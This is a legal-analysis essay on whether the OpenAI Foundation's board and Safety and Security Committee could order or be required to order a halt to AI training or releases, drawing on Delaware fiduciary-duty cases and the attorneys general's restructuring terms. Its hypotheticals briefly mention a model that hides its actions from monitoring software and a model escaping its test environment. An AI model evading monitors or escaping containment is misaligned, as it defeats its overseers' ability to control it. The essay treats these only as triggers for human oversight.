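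The Massey stockholders gained little. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine found that they had probably stated a valid oversight claim, according to Delaware Business Court Insider (2011). But he refused to block Massey's merger with another coal company, Alpha Natural Resources, according to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*. After the merger, the stockholders no longer owned Massey shares, and Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017) reports that the court eventually dismissed their claim on the company's behalf for that reason. An attorney general who sues for a charity's beneficiaries does not need to own shares and so would not face this problem.

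### Directors with a personal stake

The business judgment rule protects only disinterested directors. The family foundation in *Oberly* owned 15% of a company called Alleghany, and tax law gave it strong reasons to sell most of that stake by 1986. Its directors swapped the stake for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four directors personally held large blocks of Alleghany stock, so they might have favored Alleghany over the foundation. The court therefore required them to prove the "entire fairness" of both the negotiations and the price. It found the swap fair because the two sides had bargained hard and any other buyer would have demanded a discount.

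The burden of proof could shift in the same way if Foundation directors with shares in the company voted to continue a dangerous training run. The challenger would first have to show that enough of the directors had a significant stake in the outcome, or were too close to someone who did. In *Marchand*, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted that Blue Bell's former finance chief could decide impartially whether to sue members of the family that ran the company, because the family had given him his career and led a fundraising effort that put his name on a college building. But the court considered suing someone much harder than voting against them on a governance matter, so similar ties might not disqualify a director from voting on a halt.

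Entire fairness works well for sales, which have a price, and less well for a decision to continue a risky activity. A judge would have to ask whether the directors dealt honestly with the risk, and whether the charity did at least as well as it would have under the alternatives, including a halt. If the directors failed this test, a court would be more likely to want directors without a stake to make the decision again than to order a halt, and the business judgment rule would protect their choice. The attorney general in *Oberly* similarly asked for independent directors who could approve or reject the swap.

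The court in *Oberly* based its approach on section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute. The legislature rewrote that section in 2025 to make such transactions easier for companies to defend, and it is unclear how far the changes apply to charities.

### Can a court order a halt whatever the directors believe?

One argument for a mandatory halt relies on the sentence in *Oberly* about a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals. Taken literally, that sentence would allow a court to stop a training run that an honest, careful and disinterested board had approved. The attorney general would have to prove only the threat, not anything about anyone's beliefs or finances.

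Delaware courts have not gone that far. In both *Oberly* and *Gassis* the judges looked for such a threat, found none and left the directors' decisions in place. The same sentence also forbids actions that jeopardize the charity's assets, so a judge who read it literally might have to find both the training run and the halt unlawful. A more sensible reading covers actions that plainly contradict the purpose and leaves disputed trade-offs to the board.

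Another passage in *Oberly* better indicates when a court would order directors to do something specific. The foundation's certificate required at least three members at all times, but for eleven years it had only one, Fred Kirby. The court wrote that a timely lawsuit to make him appoint others would have succeeded. A judge could check compliance with that requirement by counting the members. The OpenAI Foundation's mission contains nothing so definite. A certificate that forbade the release of any model that failed a named test would be much easier to enforce.

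### One set of numbers, seven boards

An invented example shows how much depends on the directors' conduct. Suppose a charity's safety staff estimate that the company's next training run has a 2% chance of leading to a catastrophe. Competitors will carry on regardless, so the staff think a halt would remove only a quarter of this risk, or 0.5 percentage points. A halt would also harm the mission by delaying medical research and reducing the charity's influence on other developers. The staff consider this harm as bad as an extra 0.3 percentage points of catastrophe risk. On these figures, a halt is better by 0.2 points.

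The result depends on what competitors would do. If a halt removed only a tenth of the risk, it would gain 0.2 points and lose 0.3, so continuing would be better. The two options would be equal if a halt removed 15%.

The staff's estimate is the same for every board in the table.

| What the record shows | Likely legal result | What the law demands |
|---|---|---|
| The directors question the staff, accept the estimate and halt | The business judgment rule protects them | Nothing more |
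| The directors question the staff, conclude that a halt would remove only a tenth of the risk, record their reasons and continue | The business judgment rule protects them, even if a catastrophe follows | Attention to new evidence |
| The directors have a working reporting system but approve this run without asking about its risks | Breach of care, if they were grossly negligent | An informed decision |
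| The directors know they should have safety reporting and have never set any up | Breach of the oversight duty | A reporting system |
| The directors agree that a halt would serve the mission better, but continue because a share sale closes next month | Bad faith | A halt, or another step they honestly think protects the mission as well |
| Most of the directors own shares in the company, and they vote to continue | The directors have to prove that the decision was fair to the charity | That proof, or a new decision by disinterested directors |
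| Lawyers tell the directors that the run would clearly be a crime, and they approve it | Bad faith | An end to the illegal run |

Two of these boards study the estimate and then continue, exposing the public to the same danger. Neither board has a personal stake or breaks the law. The directors who honestly doubt the staff's figure do nothing wrong, but those who accept it and continue for the sake of a share sale breach their duty of loyalty.

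The size of the estimate matters mainly as evidence. If the staff had put the risk at 20%, a halt would be better unless it removed less than 1.5% of that risk. That figure alone would not create a duty to halt, but directors who continued would find it much harder to convince a judge that they honestly thought continuing was best for the mission.

Directors who deliberately keep themselves ignorant of a central risk breach their oversight duty, whatever an estimate of that risk would have been. A board therefore cannot escape the duty by never asking for an estimate on the grounds that a written number could later be used as evidence against it.

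### What scholars have argued

Legal scholars have written a good deal about OpenAI's structure but very little about whether a board could have a duty to halt. Aprill and colleagues discuss the related question of a board's power to intervene. They argue that the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 were fulfilling their duties if, as press reports suggested, they were assessing whether he was managing the company for its charitable purposes. This argument supports a board that wants to act, but the dismissal is not a precedent for a halt, because Helen Toner, one of those directors, denied that the board wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

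The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from stockholders but not from "superstakeholders", such as employees and technology suppliers with large stakes in future profits. If that is right, a board could recognize a duty to halt and still be unable to carry out the halt.

Two other works propose new laws. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recommends that corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This would make some oversight failures easier to prove, because a board without a committee would break a specific rule. In *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, Frazier (2025) treats OpenAI's mission as legally binding but doubts that state attorneys general have the resources to enforce it. Frazier suggests federal charters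 for the leading AI developers but does not discuss when a board must order a halt.

The open letter Not for Private Gain comes closer, because it cites the stop-and-assist commitment as an example of when racing to build AGI would undermine the mission. But it does not argue that the law could force the nonprofit to stop development. That argument would have to rest on cases about a bank, an ice cream maker and a coal mine, and a court might not accept the comparison.

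### Objections about humanity, rivals and judges

Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, finds it hard to see how a duty as broad as one to "humanity" could constrain anyone. Almost every decision about AI helps some people and harms others, so directors can always point to someone who benefits. This is a good reason to doubt that a court would ever decide which course is best for humanity. But most of the claims described above depend on other questions, such as whether directors ignored warnings, knowingly broke a statute or acted against their own beliefs.

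Latsonas also takes the phrase about a duty to humanity from OpenAI's Charter, not from the certificate. A charity's duties hold even when its beneficiaries are a large group. Glasscock readily identified the relief fund's beneficiaries as the suffering people of Sudan.

The argument that other developers would build similar systems anyway, perhaps less carefully, is harder to answer. OpenAI's best researchers might also move to those competitors and speed them up. In the numerical example, these effects would reduce the share of the risk that a halt removes, and could even make it negative, meaning that a halt would increase the risk.

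There are also reasons to think a halt would remove a larger share of the danger. Some dangers come from the company's own operations, such as a model escaping from a test environment, and stopping removes those whatever competitors do. A halt might also persuade governments or other developers to slow down, especially if the board published its evidence. Finally, every developer can argue that its competitors will continue anyway, and if each one continues for that reason, they may all continue even though they would all prefer a general stop.

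The strength of the argument varies with the kind of halt. Holding back a model achieves little if competitors already sell an equally capable one, but it could achieve a lot if the company is a year ahead. A company that pauses training may lose its lead, but it can also gain time to develop safeguards that others could use. The argument is strongest against winding down, because the company would lose nearly all its influence over what happens next.

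For a board that wants to continue, the best legal defense is probably that rivals would carry on even if the company halted. This is an uncertain prediction about other companies, and courts leave such predictions to directors. The argument does not excuse a knowing violation of the law, even if a competitor would commit the same offense. It also does not help directors who privately think it is wrong and use it as cover for protecting the share price.

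A more general doubt is whether judges can weigh a 2% chance of catastrophe against the benefits of new medicines. Delaware courts largely share this doubt, which is part of the reason for the business judgment rule. In oversight and bad-faith cases, a judge examines whether the directors made an effort and were honest, and can use the board's own risk estimate without deciding whether it is correct. Entire fairness would require more of the judge. The court in *Oberly* could compare the share price with what other buyers would have paid, but a judge assessing a risk to humanity would have no market price to use.

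Because judges limit themselves in this way, they can act against a board that lies, disregards its safety staff or profits from a reckless decision. But they can do almost nothing about directors who study the evidence, sincerely misjudge it and approve a training run that most experts would have stopped. To prevent that mistake, a legislature or the charity's certificate would have to set a definite limit in advance.

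## What the company's own directors owe to the mission and to investors

The Foundation can decide that the mission calls for a halt, but the company has to carry it out because it trains and releases the models. Microsoft, employees and other investors held 74% of the company's stock after the restructuring. Before October 2025, OpenAI owed such investors very little. The company's directors now have to weigh investors' returns in ordinary business decisions, but they must not consider those returns on safety and security issues.

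### What investors accepted before 2025

OpenAI's capped-profit business operated through limited liability companies. Delaware law lets the members of such a company reduce or remove its managers' fiduciary duties by agreement, but the implied promise of good faith and fair dealing must remain. OpenAI used this freedom to put the mission above returns.

The terms appear on the first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas was a related company whose members seem to have been mainly OpenAI staff, since their interests vested over four years and OpenAI could make them withdraw if they left. Under a notice headed "Important", the company's duty to the mission and the Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could spend all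 its cash flow on research without paying its members anything. According to ProMarket, OpenAI gave outside investors similar terms.

An investor who lost everything because OpenAI stopped training would have had little basis to complain that the managers neglected profit. *Not For Private Gain* (2025) also stressed that the nonprofit managed the business directly, through an entity it wholly owned. The charity's board could therefore order any kind of halt without persuading a second board that had duties of its own.

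The notice described the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". The word "safe" would have helped a board that wanted to stop a release, but "is developed" would have made a permanent wind-down harder to defend.

### The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation

Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only where doing so also benefits stockholders financially, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. Such a board could hold back a dangerous model on the grounds that a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers, but it would struggle to justify a halt that it expected to leave stockholders permanently poorer.

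The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have more discretion, because they must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. Sections 362 and 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*) do not rank the three. OpenAI describes its PBC as "required to advance its stated mission". That is stronger than the statute, under which directors who weigh the mission honestly may still decide that another interest matters more in a given case.

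Under section 365(b), directors who strike a balance satisfy their duties to the corporation and its stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is close to a statutory business judgment rule. The same subsection denies the intended beneficiaries any claim of their own against the directors. For the purposes of the rules on damages and indemnification, section 365(c) provides that a director who has no conflict of interest does not act disloyally or in bad faith merely by getting the balance wrong, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

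Under these default rules, the balancing duty permits a halt but almost never requires one. Suppose that delaying a model for three months would cost the company $5 billion in sales, and that its safety staff slightly favor the delay. An informed and disinterested board could delay the model or release it, and a court would almost certainly let either decision stand.

Delaware judges have said little about how the balance works. The most useful ruling is *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, which the Court of Chancery issued in July 2026. MPower Financing, a student-loan company and PBC, was short of cash and accepted $20 million from two of its lenders. The deal raised the lenders' combined holding from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. They relied on the *Revlon* rule, which requires directors who sell control of a conventional corporation to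 seek the best price reasonably available.

According to Greco and Guarnera (2026) in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, the court refused to apply that rule because it conflicts with the duty to balance. The court then dismissed the claims under section 365(b). Ervine (2026) notes in *Delaware Chancery* that the judge left open whether a court might sometimes ask if a PBC board's balance fell outside a range of reasonableness.

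The *Drakes Landing* ruling helps a board that wants to halt. If PBC directors need not seek the highest price even when control changes hands, it is hard to see why they would have to maximize returns when deciding whether to release a model. But MPower's stockholders conceded that the directors who approved the deal were disinterested, and complained only about the price, so the court did not have to judge a board that had knowingly given up a large profit for the public's sake. Nor did it settle how much weight each interest deserves. Latsonas wrote a month later that Delaware courts had not yet defined what the balance requires, and that is still broadly right.

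The default rules would have badly weakened the Foundation's control. Not For Private Gain pointed out in May 2025 that directors chosen by the nonprofit would have the same duty to balance as directors chosen by investors. The nonprofit's appointees might conclude that the balance favored profit. If the nonprofit replaced them, their successors would face the same facts and the same duty, and might conclude the same.

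### The mission-only clause

The attorneys general addressed part of this problem by requiring an exception. Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company's certificate must require its board "to consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and the directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware's statement of no objection has the same requirement. Not for Private Gain locates the clause in Article III of the certificate, which the company cannot amend without the Foundation's written approval.

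In the example of the three-month delay, the clause means the directors can't count the $5 billion in lost sales, because that is a loss to stockholders. If they agree with their staff that the delay is better for the mission, they have to delay. The clause therefore gives the company's board a duty similar to the Foundation board's, which could require a halt.

OpenAI's certificate also makes some standard legal advice risky for its directors. Greco and Guarnera recommend that PBC boards record in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests. On a safety issue, minutes showing that OpenAI's directors had weighed stockholders' returns would be evidence that they had violated the certificate. If they did so knowingly, a court might well treat it as bad faith. Section 365(b) might not protect them either, because it covers decisions that involve balancing, which the certificate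 forbids on safety issues.

Paragraph 8 describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of the corporation law, which puts a corporation's business under its board's direction except where the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. A certificate can therefore restrict how the board uses its power, or give some of that power to other people. OpenAI's clause restricts what the company's directors may consider and also covers decisions by members of the SSC, a committee of a different corporation.

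An investor could still argue that the clause is invalid because section 141(a) cannot release the directors from balancing the three interests. Under section 365(a), a PBC's board "shall" balance them, and unlike section 365(c), that section has no exception for certificates that provide otherwise. Under section 361, the PBC rules apply where they differ from the general corporation law.

The Foundation's lawyers could answer that the statute requires a board to balance interests across the whole business, so a certificate can give one interest priority on one class of decisions. Investors also hold their stock under a certificate that contains the clause. A Delaware court would probably uphold the clause on those grounds, particularly since the state's attorney general required it, but the point appears to be untested.

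A more practical weakness is that the company's directors, like the Foundation's, can still treat money as a means to the mission. The clause doesn't clearly stop them from reasoning that the company needs the $5 billion for safety research, or to stay ahead of a less careful competitor. That argument would be more convincing if they showed what the money would pay for and why the company couldn't raise it another way.

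### What counts as a safety and security issue

The clause's effect depends almost entirely on the meaning of "safety and security issues", which the memorandum does not define. The memorandum provides that these issues include all actions and decisions of the SSC's members in that role. The clause therefore covers any matter on which the committee acts, but this provision does not settle whether it covers matters that never reach the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

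Some of the surrounding text supports a broad reading. The clause covers issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise" and is not limited to releases. Delaware News described the state's terms as ensuring the primacy of the nonprofit's public safety mission "throughout the OpenAI enterprise". The California memorandum also requires people who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their duties to each, and describes those duties as "to the mission, not to private or other interests". Read literally, that wording would make the mission the only concern in every decision. But a clause about training is a poor basis for overriding the statutory duty to balance, and paragraph 8 would be unnecessary if the mission already came first everywhere.

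Other passages suggest a narrower reading. The memorandum refers to the "safety and security of AI" and of AGI, which suggests that "security" means protecting AI systems and preventing their misuse, not national security in general. It describes the SSC as overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment". Not for Private Gain called it regrettable in 2025 that the priority for the mission did not explicitly extend to subjects such as lobbying.

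Many decisions involve both safety and business. A board choosing a launch date might consider test results, a competitor's plans and the next quarter's revenue. On a narrow reading of the clause, the directors would use only the mission to decide whether the model was safe enough, and could then choose the date for commercial reasons. On a broad reading, they could not consider stockholders' returns in any part of a decision that raised a serious safety question. The broad reading fits the clause's purpose better because commercial pressure usually affects safety through timing, since a board that wants to launch by a certain date has a reason to find the test results adequate.

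The table sorts five decisions on the public wording. OpenAI's unpublished contract on the SSC's approval rights could change some of the answers.

| Decision | Does the mission-only clause apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a powerful new model | Clearly inside | The SSC can halt a release, and the clause covers all of its decisions |
| Starting or resuming a training run | Arguable, and very likely inside after a specific warning | Training can itself be dangerous, but a routine run may raise no distinct safety issue |
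| Signing a military contract | Arguable | The customer's use of a model may endanger people, but the contract also involves ordinary commercial and political questions |
| Winding down all development | Arguable if danger is the reason, otherwise outside | The reason may concern safety, but the step also ends the business |
| Signing a contract for computing power | Outside, apart from its security terms | It is mainly a decision about cost and capacity |

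The argument that paragraph 8 covers training runs is stronger than the argument that the SSC can halt them, because the memorandum's clause on halting refers specifically to releases and paragraph 8 has no such limit. Not For Private Gain counts the testing and supervision of an unreleased model, and the decision to resume training after a security failure, among the decisions paragraph 8 covers. That seems right for a model that has already escaped its test environment, but it is less obvious for a small run that repeats one the company has completed safely many times.

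It is less clear whether the clause covers the military contract. If the company's staff warned that a model was too unreliable to help select targets, that would be a safety issue in any normal sense of the words. If they objected to working with a particular government at all, the clause probably would not apply. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. A review would be good evidence that OpenAI regards such contracts as at least partly a safety matter.

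In a wind-down, the decision to stop developing AI can be separated from the steps that follow. Directors who stop because they believe the next model would be catastrophic are deciding a safety issue. When they later sell the offices or choose between bids for the remaining assets, they probably have to balance competing interests again. If the company winds down because it has run out of money, the clause would not apply even to the decision to stop.

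The clause does not cover a contract for computing power, even though the contract may make a later halt more expensive. If the company has promised to pay for data centers whether or not it uses them, pausing training saves much less money. The directors may weigh investors' returns when they sign the contract, but they may not count investors' losses under it as a reason to continue a dangerous training run.

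### What the Foundation owes the other stockholders

If the company's board refused to halt, the Foundation could replace directors, and investors might claim that it had breached a duty to them. Ordinary stockholders can vote in their own interest, but a controlling stockholder owes some duties to the others. The Foundation almost certainly counts as a controlling stockholder, even though it owns only about a quarter of the equity. Delaware's 2025 amendments to section 144 of its corporation law define the term to include a stockholder with the right to choose a majority of the board, and the Class N stock gives the Foundation that right.

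The closest case is Laster (2024), *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*. Sears Hometown had one business that lost money and another that had just become profitable. A committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the first and keep the second, and valued this plan at up to $9.58 a share. Eddie Lampert, the controlling stockholder, believed the liquidation would destroy value. When he could not persuade the committee, he removed two of its members and changed the bylaws so that the board could not liquidate quickly.

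Laster held that Lampert was entitled to do this. A controller owes no enforceable duty when refusing to sell shares or voting against a change. When voting to change the status quo, a controller must not harm the corporation or its minority stockholders intentionally or through gross negligence. Directors must also actively promote the corporation's interests. A controller who directs the corporation's decisions through its board takes on a director's duties as well.

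Laster also made Lampert prove that he had a proper aim and used reasonable means, a test called enhanced scrutiny. Lampert passed because he had discussed the plan with the committee, he had the most to lose, and the judge agreed with him that the liquidation would have raised much less than the committee expected. But he bought out the other stockholders at a price the court found unfair, and had to pay them about $18.3 million even though he seems to have sincerely thought the price was fair. A controller therefore has much more freedom to remove directors than to do business with the company.

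The 2025 amendments gave controllers further protection. Controlling stockholders no longer have to pay damages for breaching the duty of care, so investors seeking money from the Foundation would have to prove disloyalty, bad faith or an improper benefit. The amendments also created a safe harbor for transactions that benefit a controller in ways other stockholders do not share. Greco and Guarnera explain that such a transaction generally qualifies if a committee of disinterested directors approves it in good faith and without gross negligence, or if disinterested stockholders approve it. The safe harbor is a poor fit for replacing directors, which is an act by a stockholder rather than a transaction by the corporation. It might matter for the halt itself if investors argued that progress on the mission was a private benefit to the Foundation.

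### Could investors challenge a change of directors?

Investors would first point out that Lampert believed he was saving money for every stockholder, whereas the Foundation would know that a long halt was likely to cost the other stockholders a great deal. A 10% fall from the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion would have cost them $37 billion. The investors would call this intentional harm, which *Sears Hometown* forbids.

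Investors could also argue that the halt would achieve nothing. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) warn that giving people the power to override investors for a mission may hurt both the investors and the mission. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors announced in 2021 that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's license. Its parent company, Unilever, lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, then gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. Fried and Reiter expect that if an AI company gives up a business because of people with this power, rivals without such people will rush into it. If investors could prove that rivals would do that after a particular halt, the Foundation would have trouble showing that it had used reasonable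 means.

Finally, investors would argue that the directors who ordered the halt lose the protection of section 365(b) because they also have duties to the Foundation and so are not disinterested. As of September 2026, everyone on the company's board also sat on the Foundation's, according to Not For Private Gain.

The Foundation's best answer is the certificate, which bars the company's directors from considering investors' returns on safety issues. A fall in those returns therefore cannot by itself show that the Foundation has wronged the company or its investors. Even Fried and Reiter, who criticize the arrangement, accept that any duties OpenAI's directors owe investors do not prevent them from putting the mission ahead of profit. The certificate also answers much of the complaint about directors serving on two boards, because both roles require loyalty to the same mission on a safety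 issue. The Foundation would also bear its own share of the loss, about $13 billion in the example, so it would be hard to accuse it of enriching itself.

Investors might cite *Hollinger International v. Black*, which Laster discusses, but the case could also help the Foundation. The newspaper owner Conrad Black had promised in writing to support a sale process run by his company's board. He then changed the bylaws to stop the board from interfering with a different deal that suited him better, and the court struck the change down. Laster reads the promise as defining the status quo, which Black was not free to overturn. OpenAI's written promise is in its certificate. If the company's directors kept a dangerous model on sale to protect the share price, they would be the ones breaking that promise, and the Foundation would be restoring the agreed position by replacing them.

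The Foundation would probably win if it replaced directors to stop a release after serious warnings, especially if it had first tried to persuade the existing board and considered smaller measures. Its position would be weaker if it replaced them to cancel a contract for computing power. The existing directors would have been entitled to weigh investors' returns, and investors could fairly say the Foundation had removed those directors for doing their job. A wind-down would be the hardest to defend, since the clause may not cover all of it and the other stockholders could lose nearly everything.

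The new directors would still have to examine the evidence and make the decision themselves. If they had promised before seeing any test results to order a halt, they could hardly call their decision informed. The Foundation might also appear to be running the company through them, and a court could then hold it to a director's duties. It would be safer for the Foundation to choose people whose judgment it trusts and give them the safety staff's findings.

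The timing of the change may also matter. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* notes that *Sears Hometown* did not settle which test applies when a controller acts on a "clear day", before any dispute has arisen. A court might apply the more lenient business judgment rule to such an action, so the Foundation has a legal reason to appoint cautious directors before it disagrees with the company about a particular model.

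## The board's powers to order a halt and its independence in using them

The Foundation can replace the company's directors, but it also has several milder ways to bring about a halt, most of which belong to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The California Attorney General's memorandum lists these powers, and the Delaware Department of Justice lists nearly the same ones. They are clearly enough to stop a release, but whether they can stop a training run is much less certain. Nine of the eleven people on the Foundation's board also sit on the company's board.

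### Asking questions and requiring safeguards

Suppose the company plans to release a model in three weeks, and the SSC hears that the model sometimes hides its actions from the software that monitors it. The committee would probably start by asking for the test results. Under paragraph 10, its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board as an observer and receives whatever safety information that board receives. But if managers haven't told the company's directors about the problem, the chair will not learn of it this way.

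Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. The board could therefore question the researchers directly and have someone run more tests. The details are in a Support and Services Agreement that OpenAI has not published. Managers might resist some requests, because the memorandum requires that any access to advanced research preserve the value of the intellectual property.

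A request for information cannot stop anything by itself, although it delays a release if the company waits for the answer. If the answer is worrying, the SSC can require safety measures under paragraph 11, such as adding a second monitoring system or offering the model only to vetted customers.

The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but it does not need the attorney general's consent. Abolishing the power to require safety measures would break the agreement. The full board could probably make that power harder to use, for instance by requiring the committee to vote unanimously.

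### Refusing approval and halting a release

Under paragraph 9, the company and the Foundation had to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a power to object because the company would have to wait if the committee were deadlocked on launch day, instead of being free to go ahead.

The contract could weaken this right, perhaps by treating a week's silence as approval. OpenAI had to send the contract to the California Attorney General but has not published it. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not even revealed whether the right was still in place.

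Paragraph 11 lets the SSC halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Those thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI set both with very large harms in mind, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that encouraged dozens of teenagers to hurt themselves would cross neither threshold, but the SSC could still halt its release.

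Under the framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership normally decides whether to accept them, and the SSC "provides oversight". As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not added the SSC's power to halt a release to the framework. Employees who relied on the framework might assume that leadership made the final decision.

The memorandum does not define "release". A public launch plainly counts, and giving a model to selected outside testers probably does too. It is less clear whether the committee could withdraw a model that customers already use. The committee would have a good argument that it could, because withdrawal is an obvious safety measure when a danger appears after release, but the company could answer that the release had already happened.

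### Whether the committee can stop training

The published terms do not mention halting training or internal use, so to order either, the SSC would have to rely mainly on paragraph 9 and its reference to "model development". The committee might also be able to pause training under paragraph 11 by requiring the company to build a more secure training environment and prohibiting training until the work was done.

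There are good arguments on the other side. The committee oversees "processes and practices", which may mean that it approves the company's general rules for training but not each run. Paragraph 11 describes the committee's power as "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", which suggests that halting a release is the strongest measure it can order. The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". If the committee had reviewed only finished models before October 2025, the company could argue that it still needs approval only for those.

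The contract and the nonprofit board's resolution of September 15, 2024, which set out the committee's authority, would probably settle the question, but OpenAI has not published either document.

OpenAI's conduct offers little evidence of whether the SSC or either board has power over training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the pause in some training that August without mentioning the SSC or either board, which might suggest that management decides such matters. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in which the company judged a model's safeguards sufficient for release, did not mention them either, and the committee certainly has power over releases. OpenAI may leave the committee out of such announcements even when it has a role.

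The clearest written promise to stop training is in the Preparedness Framework. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. But management applies this rule and can end the halt by specifying the safeguards. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is missing from the Frontier Governance Framework, a narrower policy that OpenAI published in May 2026. OpenAI can face penalties under California's AI safety law for violating the narrower policy.

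The committee can probably impose conditions on a training run after a specific warning. It has a weaker claim to stop a routine run or to keep one stopped indefinitely. The Foundation would have to work through the company's directors to be sure of halting training.

### Replacing the company's directors

Under paragraph 2, the Foundation can use its Class N stock to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI says the Foundation "can replace directors at any time". If the company's board refused to stop a training run, the Foundation could appoint new directors, who would have to examine the evidence and vote. Training might continue in the meantime, so this method is poorly suited to an emergency.

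Stockholders, as well as the Foundation, can remove directors. Not for Private Gain reports that the company's certificate allows this by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which would be three directors on a board of nine. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could not take over the board this way, but they could punish directors who had voted for a halt.

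If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against the removal, owners of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Microsoft could block the removal by withholding its support. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, the removal would need the support of about 78% of the remaining shares.

Bracy and Aguilar (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board through the Class N stock. A sale would make a halt easier in one way, because the Foundation would then lose little money if the share price fell. But it would also lose the votes that protect its chosen directors from removal.

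Paragraph 7 protects the Class N stock. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more of it, to change its rights in a way that particularly harms the Foundation, or to amend the mission in the company's certificate. It also needs approval to change its governance guidelines. These rights prevent the company from removing the Foundation's control without its approval, but the Foundation can give up the stock if its board agrees. OpenAI has reportedly been planning to sell shares to the public, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive the sale.

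A board that orders a halt may also face a chief executive who resists it. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports that dismissing the chief executive now takes a two-thirds vote of the company's non-employee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. Altman is the only employee on the board, so six of the other eight directors would have to agree. Five of the nine directors could presumably stop a training run, but they could not dismiss a chief executive who was slow to carry out the order. The Foundation would first have to replace some of the directors who supported him.

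The new rule matters because supervising the chief executive is a central part of a nonprofit board's job. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness, testified that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, though his answer did not establish that Altman had done this.

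The table shows how far each power reaches.

| Power and paragraph | Who uses it | Stopping a release | Stopping training or internal use | Winding down development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding information (10 and 13) | SSC chair or the Foundation's board | Only if the company waits for the answer | Only if the company waits for the answer | No |
| Requiring safety measures (11) | SSC | Yes | Arguable, if the measure must come before training | No |
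| Withholding approval (9) | SSC | Yes | Depends on the unpublished contract | Very unlikely |
| Halting a release (11) | SSC | Yes | No | No |
| Refusing consent (7) | The Foundation | No | No | Can block a liquidation or major sale but not order one |
| Replacing directors (2) | The Foundation's board | Yes, if the new directors agree | Yes, if the new directors agree | Possibly, if the new directors agree |

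### What the committee has done so far

The best evidence of how the SSC uses its powers is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified that, besides its two formal requests for a delay, the committee had often asked for more information before its final review, and that the company had delayed the model as a result. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

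This shows that the committee is more than a formality, but not how independent it is. Kolter described requests, and he is not known to have said that the committee ever halted a release against management's wishes. The company's cooperation could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that mattered little to the business. A two-month delay while a competitor launched a similar product would be much stronger evidence of independence than a two-day delay to a minor update, but OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or for how long.

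Kolter's testimony weakens the harshest criticism of the Foundation, that its control of the business is "illusory." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen making that criticism when the restructuring closed. He argued that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Even without Kolter's testimony, this was an overstatement, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023.

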